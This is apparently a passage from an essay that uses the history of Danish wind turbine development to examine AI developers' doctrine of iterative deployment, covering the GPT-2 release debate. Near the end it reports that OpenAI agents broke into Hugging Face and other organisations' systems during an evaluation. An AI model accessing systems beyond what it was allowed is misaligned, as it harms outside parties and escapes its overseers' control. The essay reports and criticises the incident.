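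He also had to decide which way the rotor should turn. Traditional Danish rotors and the Tvind blades turned counterclockwise. His wife Tove, who disliked the collective at Tvind, suggested clockwise instead, and nearly all large wind turbines now turn that way. Incremental development preserves such choices whether or not they have technical merit.

Builders bought the rest of the turbine from suppliers' catalogues. Jørgensen and a student, Henrik Stiesdal, used standard gearboxes and generators in the machine they developed at Herborg. Vestas, a maker of farm equipment and truck cranes, gave up its experiments with a vertical-axis turbine in 1979 and bought a licence for the Herborg design. Nordtank, which made road tankers, and Danregn, which made irrigation equipment and later sold its turbines as Bonus, developed similar machines. All three companies started with Økær blades and moved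 through the same series of turbine sizes.

| Rating | Rotor | Swept area | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 kW | 10 m | 79 m² | Upwind rotor with 5 m blades, 1978 |
| 30 kW | 10 m | 79 m² | Larger generator, same length of blade |
| 55 kW | 15 m | 177 m² | New 7.5 m blade, 1980 |

The first of these steps was small, because the builders kept the rotor and changed the generator. The second more than doubled the swept area, the same proportional increase as NASA made from the Mod-1 to the Mod-2, and required a new blade, which failed within a year. Bonus took smaller steps afterwards. Its 95-, 150- and 300-kilowatt turbines each swept 55% to 70% more area than the one before.

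### Blades that failed in storms

Økær delivered the first 7.5-metre blades to Vestas in March 1980. Nobody had a rig that could test a blade of that size, so Grove-Nielsen and his colleagues used the kind of echo sounder found on ships to measure how far the blades bent on a working turbine.

Nine days before Christmas, a blade buckled in a storm on a Vestas turbine at Hinnerup, near Aarhus. The turbine stood at the edge of a gorge, where the wind was turbulent. It also limited its power in strong wind by turning partly sideways, so that the air struck the rotor at an angle and the blades flexed repeatedly. But Grove-Nielsen mostly blamed the blade itself, which had a weak design and a manufacturing flaw.

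A local blacksmith built him a test rig in less than a week. He and Finn Hansen, who managed Vestas's wind business, bent a blade until it broke. The skin gave way at a weak spot where two pieces of foam met inside the blade. This test would probably have exposed the design fault at very little cost before anybody installed a blade, which would have been better than learning about it from turbines in use.

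By then Økær had delivered 20 sets of blades, and Vestas had to replace the blades on every 55-kilowatt turbine it had sold. Økær, Vestas and materials researchers from Risø spent three months on a new design, with a spar along the inside to stop the skin from buckling. In spring 1981 they loaded the first new blade to prove its strength, and the wind department at Risø took part in such a test for the first time. In February, Nordtank had persuaded Grove-Nielsen to deliver a reinforced set without a test because it was in a hurry to put up its first 55-kilowatt turbine.

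The replacements ruined Økær because they took up most of its production and earned too little. In May 1981 the power company cut off Økær's electricity because the firm could not pay its bill. Grove-Nielsen licensed his designs to Coronet, a boatbuilder, and sent a skilled worker to train its staff. Økær went bankrupt soon afterwards, but the customers still got their blades. If Økær had closed without licensing the designs, much of what it had learned from its mistakes might have been lost.

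When a hurricane hit Denmark in November 1981, the same turbine at Hinnerup lost another blade. This time, according to Winds of Change, the glass strands at the root had failed from fatigue. Hütter's joint was very sensitive to how tight the owner kept the bolts. Coronet and Grove-Nielsen developed a cast steel root, which did well in a test directed by Risø in May 1982. It added 15% to the price of a blade, and they sold five sets. Most customers preferred a cheaper improvement to the old root. Many blades with the old type of root were still working 25 years later, so this choice was less reckless than it may seem.

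Vestas decided to make its own blades. Gipe and Möllerström date the decision to the failures of the winter of 1980–81, but Winds of Change places it after the hurricane a year later. The later date is more likely to be right, because Winds of Change is by Grove-Nielsen, who supplied Vestas with blades. Vestas was still buying blades of his design in 1985.

Vestas also redesigned the rest of the machine in 1981. Jørgensen and Stiesdal had mounted the rotor directly on the gearbox, so the gearbox bore the rotor's weight and the buffeting of the wind. In the new V15, a long main shaft in two large bearings carried those loads. Vestas put the brake on this slow shaft, so that stopping the rotor no longer strained the gearbox. Bonus did the same. A brake on the slow shaft has to be larger and costs more, and Nordtank kept its brake on the fast side of the gearbox. Gipe and Möllerström consider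 the Vestas and Bonus machines more rugged as a result.

*Winds of Change* lists 179 turbines of the first 55-kilowatt Vestas model and 975 of a 65-kilowatt V15 that followed. Vestas grew from 200 employees to 870 on large orders from California, according to its *From 1971-1986*, and nearly went bankrupt when that market failed. Bonus expanded more cautiously and never went bankrupt. Stiesdal became technical director of Bonus, which Siemens eventually bought.

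### Owners, inspectors and the subsidy

Grove-Nielsen could visit broken turbines because he knew most turbine owners. In June 1978 he, Stiesdal and another enthusiast inspected a different maker's blade the day after it broke. Such personal contact becomes harder with hundreds of turbines, and Denmark developed more formal arrangements.

From 1979 the owners' association collected figures on every turbine in Denmark. Heymann and Nielsen (2013) report in *Hybridization of Electric Utility Regimes* that these covered each turbine's owner, manufacturer and monthly electricity production, and they credit the statistics with making the market unusually transparent. If two turbines of the same make stood a few kilometres apart and one produced half as much as the other, the owner of the weaker one had reason to ask why. If a whole make did badly, buyers could avoid it. Manufacturers could hardly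 hide poor results, because the figures came from their customers.

Production figures show poor reliability much better than they show danger. A turbine without an overspeed brake produces as much electricity as one with a brake until it overspeeds. The turbines at Herborg and Stoholm could have had excellent production records in August 1978. Someone also had to inspect the machines, which was the job of the test station at Risø.

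The station opened in 1978. Its engineers inspected prototypes and published a handbook on wind turbine design calculations, *Basismateriale for beregning af propelvindmøller* (Andersen, Krabbe and colleagues, 1979). When the founders of Bonus had finished their first turbine, visitors from Risø told them that a bearing housing would slip and that a plate was too weak for the loads on it. The founders corrected both faults before the next visit, so neither had to be discovered in use.

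The station's opinion mattered because a turbine's eligibility for a government grant depended on it. In August 1979 the Danish parliament agreed to pay 30% of the price of a new turbine. It later reduced the grant, then abolished it in 1986. At 30%, a buyer paid 70 kroner for an eligible turbine priced at 100, so an ineligible one at the same price cost 43% more, a difference few manufacturers could have survived.

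The tax credits for approved turbines mentioned earlier may be this grant, loosely described. According to a 1995 report by the research institute AKF, cited by the Danish Energy Agency, the approval scheme gave the test station an important role in the state's support for the market. *A Comparative Assessment of Wind Turbine Innovation and Diffusion Policies* (Neij and Andersen, 2012) dates both the subsidies and Risø's authority to certify turbines to 1979, so the two were probably linked from the start.

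A history by Risø's successor, DTU Wind Energy (2019), lists a first Danish approval scheme for turbines under the housing ministry in 1979 and a second under the energy ministry in 1981. Heymann and Nielsen, however, write that Risø's system approval scheme began in 1991. A government order on the type approval and certification of wind turbines does date from May of that year. Type approval is an independent body's finding that a turbine model meets set requirements. The year 1991 most likely marks a more formal version of an existing practice.

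The early requirements seem to have come from particular cases. After the accident at Hinnerup in December 1980, the station banned limiting power by turning the rotor out of the wind. The ban applied to every manufacturer, including those that had not lost a blade. *Risø's Design Basis for Small to Medium Size Danish Windmills* (1985) later set out a simple common standard, which the station had developed while licensing turbines. It defined the loads a designer had to allow for, provided the turbine also met certain functional requirements. By then, inspectors had been approving turbines for about six years, so they must have relied a good deal on their own judgement at first.

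It is unclear when Risø made a tip brake or its equivalent compulsory. By 1988 the principle had spread beyond Denmark. IEA Wind (1988), an international research programme, found broad agreement that a turbine needed at least two independent safety systems of different types, each able to keep the rotor at an acceptable speed. Participants still disagreed about whether one of them had to use air resistance, as Grove-Nielsen's did, and noted that such requirements often became prohibitively expensive on large turbines.

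Stiesdal, who by then had spent four decades in the industry, told DTU Wind Energy that its greatest benefit had probably been the approval schemes and their connection with research. The interview was for an anniversary book, where harsh criticism is unlikely, though he does say that researchers in the 1980s and 1990s were sometimes interested in different things from the manufacturers. Evidence from the Netherlands gives his view some independent support. The country introduced subsidies and opened a test station in 1981, but Neij and Andersen report that Dutch manufacturers got no help there with improving their turbines, and that they learned less from experience than the Danes.

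### How many turbines does it take to find a fault?

Danish builders also had many turbines running at once, which helped them find rare faults sooner. Suppose a fault causes a failure once every 50,000 running hours on average, and each turbine runs for 6,000 hours a year, a little over two thirds of the time. A hundred turbines run for 600,000 hours a year, so the failure should occur about 600,000 / 50,000 = 12 times. For a single prototype, the expected number is 6,000 / 50,000 = 0.12. If failures happen at random, the prototype has a 1 − e^(−0.12) chance, or about 11%, of failing at least once in a year. On average, the first failure would come after a month among the hundred turbines and after more than eight years in the prototype.

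The same fault would have had a less than 1% chance of appearing in the 420 hours that Growian ran, and about a 27% chance in the 16,000 hours run by the three Mod-2 turbines in Washington State. These machines broke down often, but from common faults, so their engineers would have had little chance to find the rarer ones.

The calculation assumes that the turbines are identical, that the fault is equally likely to occur in any running hour, and that failures are independent. It also assumes that somebody reports the failures and recognises that they have the same cause, since twelve owners who each replace a broken part without telling anyone learn very little.

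Some hours of operation teach builders much more than others. In 1981, about 250 Danish turbines faced winds of 35 metres a second for ten minutes. Nine failed and 30% suffered damage. Those ten minutes amounted to only about 40 turbine-hours, but they revealed more than months of moderate wind would have. A large fleet spread across the country still helps, because it is more likely to have turbines where the worst weather strikes.

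Faults that take years to appear are a more serious difficulty. If a crack takes 20,000 hours to grow to a dangerous length, a hundred new turbines will show no failures for more than three years. They will then fail at about the same time, by which point the manufacturer may have sold several hundred more. A large fleet reveals this kind of fault no sooner than one prototype of the same age. To find such faults earlier, Grove-Nielsen built a rig in 1984 that shook four blades close to their natural frequency, day and night for months, to wear them out faster than the wind would. He ran a cable from it to his house a mile away so that he could listen to the blades from his bedroom.

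Builders can learn more from a fleet of identical turbines, but such a fleet is also more vulnerable to common-cause failure, in which many units fail together because they share a part or a design. By 1980–81 about twenty manufacturers in four countries were using blades of the Økær design. This spread the tip brake quickly, and it would have spread a serious defect just as quickly.

The industry was lucky that when Vestas had to replace all its 7.5-metre blades in December 1980, Nordtank and Bonus had not yet built a 55-kilowatt turbine. One of Bonus's founders later thought that being a little behind had spared the firm some of its competitors' accidents. If these three leading Danish manufacturers had moved at the same speed, they would all have faced the same recall that winter, when their only blade supplier was about to go bankrupt. By the mid-1980s Denmark had three blade makers,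 so a fault in one design could no longer stop the whole industry. But a correction by one blade maker no longer reached every turbine manufacturer automatically, and manufacturers depended more on Risø to pass it on.

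## Was it the gradual method that made the Danish turbines succeed?

American public spending on wind research from 1975 to 1988 was about twenty times Denmark's, yet by 1990 Danish manufacturers had supplied 45% of the world's turbine capacity. *Creating Technological Momentum* (Sovacool and Sawin, 2010) takes both figures from the historian Matthias Heymann. The 45% includes Danish turbines installed abroad. According to the US Energy Information Administration's *Wind Energy Developments* (1999), three quarters of the world's wind capacity in 1990 was in the United States. Danish turbines in the United States, mostly in California, must therefore have made up at least 20% of the world's capacity.

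The United States had about 45 times as many people as Denmark, so Danes paid more than twice as much per head. But a good turbine design costs no less to develop in a small country, so the gap in total spending still needs explaining. The American focus on large turbines may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. *Bricolage versus breakthrough* (Garud and Karnøe, 2003) puts American spending at about $486 million between 1974 and 1992, with three quarters going to contractors developing large turbines and the rest to small ones. If the ratio of twenty to one held throughout, the Americans spent about five times the entire Danish budget on small turbines alone.

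### Bricolage, hubris and science

Garud and Karnøe call the Danish pattern *bricolage*, French for making do with whatever is at hand. In their account, many people contributed to a design that nobody had planned as a whole. Their contributions built up a momentum that helped later builders but also restricted them, because it became harder to depart from what everyone else was using. Garud and Karnøe call the American pattern "breakthrough", an attempt to leap past existing turbines with superior science.

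The two patterns led to different responses when a turbine broke. Sovacool and Sawin, who draw on Garud and Karnøe, write that American engineers mistook early failures for the normal problems of a new machine. Several companies had a two-year backlog of orders in the early 1980s, so they repaired the broken turbines without changing the design. One research director complained that lawsuits were the only feedback his company received.

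On this account, the size of the steps matters less than how many people report back and whether the designer listens. Terry Mehrkam, the Pennsylvanian builder who did not change his design after several runaways, is a sad example. In 1981, when he was 34, a blade of one of his own turbines struck and killed him at a wind farm east of San Diego. Gipe's *Lessons from the Death of Terry Mehrkam* reports that California's workplace safety regulator found he had climbed the tower without fall protection and had either fallen or been thrown off. Wind Works' *Photos of Mehrkam Wind Turbines* includes a recollection of an earlier meeting, at which Mehrkam confirmed a frightening rumour about his methods and added that he wore a safety rope round his waist.

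Gipe and Möllerström compare Mehrkam with Riisager, the Danish carpenter. Both were craftsmen working at home, but Mehrkam was less skilled, or knew fewer people with the skills he lacked, and he started with a turbine that was too big for him. (They list pivoting blade tips on his 1978 model in a table, but write in the text that his turbines had no overspeed control. If he did fit the tips, they didn't prevent the runaways.) Mehrkam had plenty of experience of failure, but he seems to have had no blade supplier, inspector or owners' association that could have made him act on it.

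Heymann puts more weight on attitude. According to Gipe's review of his 1995 book, *Die Geschichte der Windenergienutzung 1890-1990*, Heymann tries to explain how Denmark, with its craft tradition, succeeded where Germany and the United States failed despite their greater scientific knowledge. He answers that the style of development partly determined the outcome. He devotes a section of the book to technological hubris, and uses the word again in the title of his 1998 article, *Signs of hubris*.

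The gradual method is probably part of the explanation, since the sponsors of Growian overruled two engineers who wanted to scale up gradually. But it is easy to blame hubris after a machine has failed. The teachers and volunteers at Tvind set out to build the largest wind turbine in the world without ever having built one. If it had thrown a blade in 1978, historians would probably cite it as an example of hubris.

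Hendry and Harborne (2011), in *Changing the view of wind power development*, object to the emphasis on making do. They argue that experience-based learning and science-based research competed throughout the history of the Danish industry, that neither won conclusively, and that a reassertion of science was "ultimately decisive for long-term success". They also think the Danish industry reversed the usual sequence, in which research comes first and makers learn by doing only after they have something to sell. Danish builders sold turbines first, and research became more important as the industry matured.

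The Danish tradition always included some science. *The importance of basic research for inventions and innovations* traces Danish wind power to Poul la Cour, a physicist who started generating electricity from wind in 1891, when traditional windmills could capture only 7% of the wind's energy. Juul had a wind tunnel, and Risø's engineers found mistakes in the first Bonus turbine by inspecting it. Much of the dispute is therefore about which period is being explained. Garud and Karnøe's account fits the years up to about 1990 well, but it explains less convincingly how the same companies came to build machines a hundred times as powerful.

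Klaassen, Miketa and colleagues (2003), in *Public R&D and Innovation*, tried to separate the effects of experience and research statistically, using data from Denmark, Germany and Britain. They started from the standard learning curve, in which the cost of a unit of capacity falls by a fixed percentage whenever the total capacity ever installed doubles. They then added a second term for the stock of knowledge from public research:

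cost = A × C^(−α) × K^(−β)

Here A is a constant, C is cumulative capacity and K is the stock of knowledge. New research spending adds to K after a delay, and old research gradually loses its value. Each doubling of C multiplies the cost by 2^(−α), and each doubling of K multiplies it by 2^(−β). Klaassen and colleagues estimated that doubling capacity reduced costs by 5.4% and doubling the stock of knowledge reduced them by 12.6%.

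A doubling of research knowledge cuts cost more than a doubling of capacity, but capacity can double far more often than a research budget can. Denmark had about 0.7 megawatts of wind power in 1979 and 1,771 at the end of 1999, which is more than eleven doublings. At 5.4% each, they would have almost halved the cost. The stock of research knowledge would have had to grow roughly 25-fold, or double between four and five times, for the same reduction. The calculation is only illustrative, because it applies the estimated rates to a longer period and treats the two effects as independent. It also covers only cost, and a cheap turbine can still be unreliable or dangerous.

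The kind of research matters too. In *Pathways to commercial wind power in the US, Europe and Japan*, Harborne and Hendry (2009) studied field trials and demonstration projects and found it difficult to identify how many of the key participants had benefited. Their later defence of science therefore hardly extends to the big state prototypes.

### Subsidies, buyers and Gedser

Danish firms had other advantages that might explain their success without the gradual method, but American firms had more generous subsidies. Denmark paid up to 30% of the price of a turbine, while federal and state tax credits covered half the cost of a project in California from 1981 to 1985. Sovacool and Sawin write that California received more than 95% of the world's new turbines in those years.

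However, the two subsidies rewarded different things. California's developers received credits for investing, even if their turbines produced little electricity. Danish buyers had to choose an approved turbine, and Sovacool and Sawin report that operators had to supply annual performance figures in return for support. The Danish subsidy therefore paid for part of the feedback loop. It was one reason that learning from use happened, and so not really a rival explanation for the turbines' success.

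American money also made the Danish companies large. Without the Californian credits, they might have built equally good turbines but won a much smaller share of the world market, so their 45% share is a poor measure of how well the Danish method worked.

A second possible explanation is the Danish home market. The American Wind Energy Association, a trade body, wrote in about 1993 that domestic sales of 50 to 70 megawatts a year had sustained Danish manufacturers for nearly two decades. Sales cannot have been that high for the whole period, because they would have added up to about 1,000 megawatts in Denmark alone, which the association gives as the total for all of Europe. But Danish buyers were important after the Californian market collapsed. Gipe (2001), in *European Experience*, describes how the surviving manufacturers turned back to Denmark and grew steadily there for a decade. The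 home market is a better explanation for the manufacturers' survival than for the quality of their turbines.

Gipe also stresses geography. Denmark is small enough that manufacturers could service their turbines from the factory, whereas American firms had to look after machines scattered across a continent. Danish farm equipment makers were struggling in the late 1970s and had spare capacity, and their rural customers were used to sturdy machines. These advantages were real, but closeness to the factory cannot explain why Danish turbines also did well in California.

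Juul's gradual method was evidently not enough without buyers. He had a sound design by the late 1950s, but no industry followed. J. Hoffman, a scholar of energy transitions quoted in *(Wind) Power to the People* (Hudson, 2017), explains that expensive imported fuel had persuaded an electricity company and a government committee to support Juul. That support disappeared when nuclear power began to look like a serious alternative, just as turbines were ready to grow.

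The Gedser turbine was perhaps the Danes' greatest advantage. The builders of the 1970s had a working layout to copy, and when their rotors spun out of control, they found a tested remedy on the same machine. But the Americans had access to it too. NASA studied the operation of Juul's turbine, according to Gipe and Möllerström, and then followed the Smith-Putnam layout instead. Juul had also developed the design over three successive machines, so Gedser counts as evidence for incremental development by an earlier builder.

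### Danish and American turbines in California

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from California. Developers installed nearly 11,000 turbines there from 1980 to the late 1980s, more than 4,600 of them Danish, according to Gipe and Möllerström. The Danish and American machines stood in the same mountain passes, and their owners could claim the same tax credits. The machines were also similar in size, which makes this comparison fairer than one between a 15-metre Vestas and a 91-metre Boeing.

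The typical American turbine had a light, fast rotor downwind of the tower, much as Hütter would have recommended. Gipe and Möllerström compare the designs by dividing the mass of the rotor and the machinery behind it by the area the rotor sweeps. The Carter 25, whose designer came from the helicopter maker Bell, had less than 5 kilograms per square metre. Its rotor was 10 metres across, and everything on top of the tower weighed less than 400 kilograms. For their swept area, the Danish 15-metre Bonus and 17-metre Vestas were about three times as heavy as the Carter and about twice as heavy as most American turbines.

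The light machines did badly. In *Failed Dream*, Gipe describes a rotor that let the blades change their pitch without bearings in the hub. The design was simple and cheap in theory, but the nearly 400 turbines in California that used it all ended up as scrap. By 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Second Wind for Energy Industry*, companies that had invested in wind power faced chronic breakdowns, and bankruptcies and lawsuits were common. *Harvesting the wind*, an account from the 1980s, reports that Californian developers had turned to more durable Danish machines.

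Heavy construction may therefore explain much of the Danish success. An engineer who does not know exactly how hard the wind will push can make the parts thicker than the calculations require, which costs more but protects against loads nobody anticipated. Danish makers of farm machinery built this way by habit, so their first turbines were sturdy partly because of caution, before the makers had much experience with turbines to learn from.

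But weight cannot fully explain the Danish turbines' success. The heavy early turbines still spun out of control when their brakes failed, because a thick shaft does not stop a rotor from overspeeding, and Vestas's first 7.5-metre blades buckled in a storm. A safety margin makes an error in the calculations less likely to destroy the machine before anyone notices the error, which gives the builder time to fix it.

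The Californian comparison also has weaknesses. *California Projects Show Steady Improvements* (Gipe, 1995) found that identical Vestas turbines yielded 10% to 15% more electricity at one site than at another in the same district. Some American machines may therefore have performed poorly because of where they stood. A group of Enertech turbines in the Salinas Valley produced at best 280 kilowatt-hours a year per square metre of rotor, when 500 was respectable, and Wind Works' *Mystery Wind Turbines of the Salinas Valley Wind Rush* attributes this mainly to the site. American manufacturers also tended to be new and short of capital, so a firm could disappear after 1985 even if its turbines worked.

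Enertech improved its turbines gradually but still collapsed when the tax credits expired. Its first small turbine had no overspeed protection, and the company learned from experience to add brakes at the blade tips, much as the Danes had done. It sold more than 500 of a larger model in California. A version at a government research station in Texas went through several revisions and stayed in service for most of two decades.

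US Windpower's record counts against the idea that the Danish design was the key to success. The company grew out of the financial and aerospace community around Boston. Its turbines had downwind rotors and a more complicated hub than the Danish ones, with a mechanism for turning each whole blade. Yet by the end of 1986 the company had installed 2,700 machines, more than any other manufacturer, and most of its turbines were still in service in 2014.

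It got there fairly gradually. In 1980 the company put up thirty 30-kilowatt turbines on a mountain in New Hampshire, but they were not a success. In 1981 it introduced a 17-metre, 50-kilowatt model in California, with about twice the swept area. It then doubled the power to 100 kilowatts while keeping the same rotor diameter. Gipe found that the fleet's yield rose by about a third between 1986 and 1988, and that in northern California the fleet was the most consistent of the five makes he compared, including Bonus.

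Wind Works reports that the fleet produced 800 kilowatt-hours per square metre in the mid-1980s. That date is probably too early, because the yield was still rising in 1988 and not all of the 4,000 turbines in the claim existed in 1986. Even so, the machines clearly performed well.

US Windpower both made its turbines and ran the wind farms, so a broken part cost the company money directly, and its repair crews and designers had the same employer. Danish owners had to pool their figures and press manufacturers to get a similar result. The two arrangements suggest that learning from use mattered more than the number of blades, the side of the tower the rotor was on, or the national tradition. Garud and Karnøe's verdict that American research led to no viable turbine technology is fair to the government programmes but would be unfair to the American industry as a whole.

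The company, by then called Kenetech, collapsed in 1996, which Gipe and Möllerström attribute to hubris. In the early 1990s it had moved to a 33-metre turbine whose rotor speed varied with the wind. The rotor swept nearly four times the area of the old one. Faults led to heavy warranty costs. Howden, the Scottish firm whose blades all broke, had made a similar mistake earlier. It had never manufactured turbines before, yet Gipe calculates that its first Californian turbine swept two and a half times the area of the Danish machines of the day. In 1995, when Kenetech was testing a 46-metre prototype, Gipe warned the company not to forget Howden.

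### State prototypes at Nibe, Tjæreborg and Näsudden

Denmark also had a state-funded programme of large turbines, so the two approaches can be compared within one country. Karnøe, in *Technological innovation and industrial organization in the Danish wind industry*, lists Denmark with Britain and West Germany as places where top-down development failed. The operating hours, from Gipe and Möllerström, suggest that this judgement is too harsh. The table includes two Swedish state turbines because the second ran longer than any of the Danish ones.

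| Turbine | Installed | Rotor | Rating | Swept area | Operating hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nibe A | 1979 | 40 m | 630 kW | 2.8 times Gedser | 8,414 |
| Nibe B | 1980 | 40 m | 630 kW | 2.8 times Gedser | 29,400 |
| Tjæreborg | 1988 | 61 m | 2,000 kW | 2.3 times Nibe B | 44,000 |
| Näsudden | 1983 | 75 m | 2,000 kW | | 11,400 |
| Näsudden II | 1993 | 80 m | 3,000 kW | 1.1 times Näsudden | 61,469 |

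Engineers built the two Nibe turbines as an experiment, with the same size and power but different rotors. Nibe A had struts and wires, like the Gedser turbine, while Nibe B had free-standing blades that could turn along their whole length. The Gedser arrangement did not suit the larger size, and Nibe A's rotor soon needed repair. Nibe B ran for more hours than any other research turbine of the early 1980s. The pair cost less than two thirds as much as the American Mod-1. The electricity company Elsam then enlarged the better design at Tjæreborg. That turbine took several years to become reliable, reaching 80% availability in 1992.

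The builders took moderate steps, compared alternatives and applied what they had learned. This was incremental development by the definition used here, even though the state paid for it. It produced turbines that worked tolerably well, but the commercial industry did not develop from them. Preben Maegaard, a Danish wind pioneer whom Gipe and Möllerström cite, says today's technology came from elsewhere.

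The most likely reason is that the state programme learned too slowly. In the eight years between the state's Nibe B and Tjæreborg turbines, commercial turbines grew from 22 kilowatts to several hundred, with thousands in service and a new model from manufacturers every two or three years. The state turbines were also expensive. Tjæreborg cost more than ten times as much as the Tvind turbine, which has run for 103,000 hours.

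Gipe and Möllerström claim that Tjæreborg was the longest-running turbine in any national research programme. This may have been true when Elsam removed it in 2000, but their own table shows that Näsudden II, on the Swedish island of Gotland, ran for longer. Näsudden II is hard to fit into a simple story about Danish success, because it had two blades, was rated at 3 megawatts and replaced a turbine from the same sort of programme as the American prototypes. It ran for more than five times as many hours as that first Näsudden turbine.

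The second turbine's rotor was only 14% larger in area, and its designers had ten more years of experience. Large state-funded machines could evidently become reliable when the builders fixed one machine's problems before building a much larger one. But by 1993 manufacturers were selling turbines of up to 500 kilowatts, so a reliable large two-bladed turbine came too late to start an industry.

In these cases, the gradual method of learning from use, with moderate steps and enough machines, best explains why some turbines became reliable. This explanation fits US Windpower and Näsudden II as well as Vestas. It does not explain who sold the most turbines, because Danish firms' sales also depended on buyers, subsidies and the luck of having suitable turbines ready when California started paying for them.

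### When mistakes became expensive

According to Gipe and Möllerström, Karnøe himself warned that learning through failure, the most effective way to gain knowledge in the 1980s, would become less useful as turbines grew and mistakes cost more. Danish manufacturers had already become more analytical by then, which fits Hendry and Harborne's argument.

Larger turbines do not make faults much harder to find. Vineyard Wind, off the coast of Massachusetts, has a planned capacity of 806 megawatts from 62 turbines. The same capacity would have taken about 14,700 of the 55-kilowatt machines of 1981. But 62 turbines, each running 6,000 hours a year, accumulate 372,000 hours, so a fault that occurs on average once every 50,000 hours should appear within about seven weeks. Each failure, however, is now more expensive. In 1980 a local blacksmith could build a test rig in a week, and a small firm could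 replace twenty sets of blades, although doing so ruined the firm.

The Danish wind farm at Horns Rev, in the North Sea, opened in 2002 with eighty 2-megawatt Vestas turbines. Transformers and generators began to fail, and in 2004 Vestas took down the machinery of all eighty turbines and repaired it on land. Salt and damp seem to have contributed to the failures. If so, moving turbines out to sea was a large step in itself, and experience on land was a poor guide to it.

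Siemens Gamesa, which absorbed Bonus, had even more expensive problems. In June 2023 its parent, Siemens Energy, withdrew its profit forecast because turbine components were failing more often than expected. In August it estimated that quality problems in onshore turbines would cost €1.6 billion. The faults affected blades and main bearings in newer models, and many of these turbines had already been delivered to customers. An AI developer would face the same problem if a model's harmful behaviour emerged only after millions of people had come to depend on it.

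Manufacturers have responded by trying to make more failures happen before turbines are sold. To issue a type certificate, the modern form of type approval, an independent body checks the design calculations, the results of full-size blade tests, measurements from a prototype and the manufacturer's production methods. According to CFA (2022), a research-policy centre at Aarhus University, the Danish industry has built a large system of test facilities and continues to expand it, with the state changing laws where necessary. This testing is much closer to planned release than anything the builders of 1978 did.

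The blade test puts decades of wear on a blade in months. Engineers bolt the blade's root to a massive block and shake the blade close to its natural frequency, as Grove-Nielsen did in 1984. They also bend it further than it usually bends in service. As a rule of thumb, the fatigue damage each bend does to fibreglass grows with about the tenth power of the load. A load 30% above normal therefore does about 1.3^10, or 14, times the damage, so a few million bends on the rig can do as much damage as a much larger number in the wind.

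Such a test can show that a design is strong enough, but not that every blade made later matches the one tested. In July 2024 a 107-metre blade broke on a turbine at Vineyard Wind, and foam and fibreglass washed up on Nantucket's beaches. Federal regulators stopped the wind farm from generating. The manufacturer, GE Vernova, had run a prototype near Rotterdam since 2019 and had obtained a type certificate for the design. It blamed the failure on poor bonding at the factory, which its own quality checks should have caught.

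Blades of the same type also failed twice that year at Dogger Bank, off the English coast. GE Vernova attributed one failure to an installation error and the other to leaving the rotor in a fixed position during a storm. If the company is right, none of the three failures resulted from a design fault, and more tests of the design would not have prevented them. After the Vineyard Wind accident, GE Vernova rechecked the inspection records of other blades from the same factory and began removing blades it had already installed.

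## What do AI developers mean by iterative deployment, and what is the alternative?

As turbines grew, manufacturers did more of their testing before selling them. OpenAI describes its history as a move in the other direction, from holding models back to learning from their release. That history begins with GPT-2, a text-writing model from 2019. OpenAI and its former head of policy research disagree about the lessons of that release.

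### GPT-2 and the dispute about caution

GPT-2 could write poetry and several coherent paragraphs, but then tended to drift into nonsense. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights, because it feared malicious use of the full model. Versions with 355 million and 774 million weights followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. According to *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), many academics thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, and some people suspected a publicity stunt.

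Each version had two to three times as many weights as the one before. Danish builders enlarged their rotors by similar proportions, though the number of weights is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Unlike Vestas, which could replace a faulty blade, OpenAI could not have recalled the weights of a version that turned out to be harmful, so its only chance to reconsider was in the months between versions.

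By 2023 gradual release was OpenAI's explicit policy. The company aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued for releasing weaker systems first, to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. It wanted "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration", because most expert predictions had been wrong and planning without such feedback was difficult. It also called for independent audits before new releases and for public standards on when to stop a training run. OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if the harms of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits.

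OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025, ties the case for iterative deployment to how AGI will arrive. If it arrives in a sudden jump, developers can only practise for that moment, by treating today's systems with more caution than they seem to need. If it arrives gradually, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI said it used to expect a sudden jump but now expects gradual progress, and gave its handling of GPT-2 as an example of the "outsized caution" that came with its earlier view.

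Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, took part in the discussions about GPT-2 and objected to this account. He wrote that OpenAI was already practicing iterative deployment when it released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden jump. The release schedule supports him. OpenAI is right that it initially withheld the model, but it released all of it over the next nine months.

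Brundage was more worried about the burden of proof. He thought OpenAI was implying that worries are alarmist and that only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger should stop a release. That reading is a little harsh, since OpenAI also wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. But GPT-2 is a poor example of excessive caution. The delay lasted nine months, and the lack of any disaster afterwards doesn't show that it was a mistake, just as a turbine owner hasn't wasted money on tip brakes that have never had to open.

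Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended iterative deployment again at the DealBook Summit in New York on 18 November 2026. OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on computers, had recently broken into the AI platform Hugging Face and other organisations' systems. *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that draws on the New York Times, reports that Altman called these incidents learning experiences. He argued that the only known way to make the technology safe is to confront reality.

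The break-in at Hugging Face is odd evidence for this argument, because it happened during an evaluation. OpenAI learned from it, but the break-in harmed a company that had not agreed to take part. If a model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it, the release date is a poor guide to when outsiders are first at risk.

### Four claims behind the doctrine

The case for iterative deployment rests on four claims, each of which could be true without the others: AI progress is continuous, future failures will resemble today's, use reveals faults that tests miss, and society needs time to adapt.

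Continuity matters because a model only slightly more capable than the last one should fail in ways only slightly worse. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes, but he doubted that OpenAI's systems would always differ so little. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's safety rules, identifies jumps in ability as the biggest danger, because developers may fail to anticipate them in the situations where a mistake would be worst.

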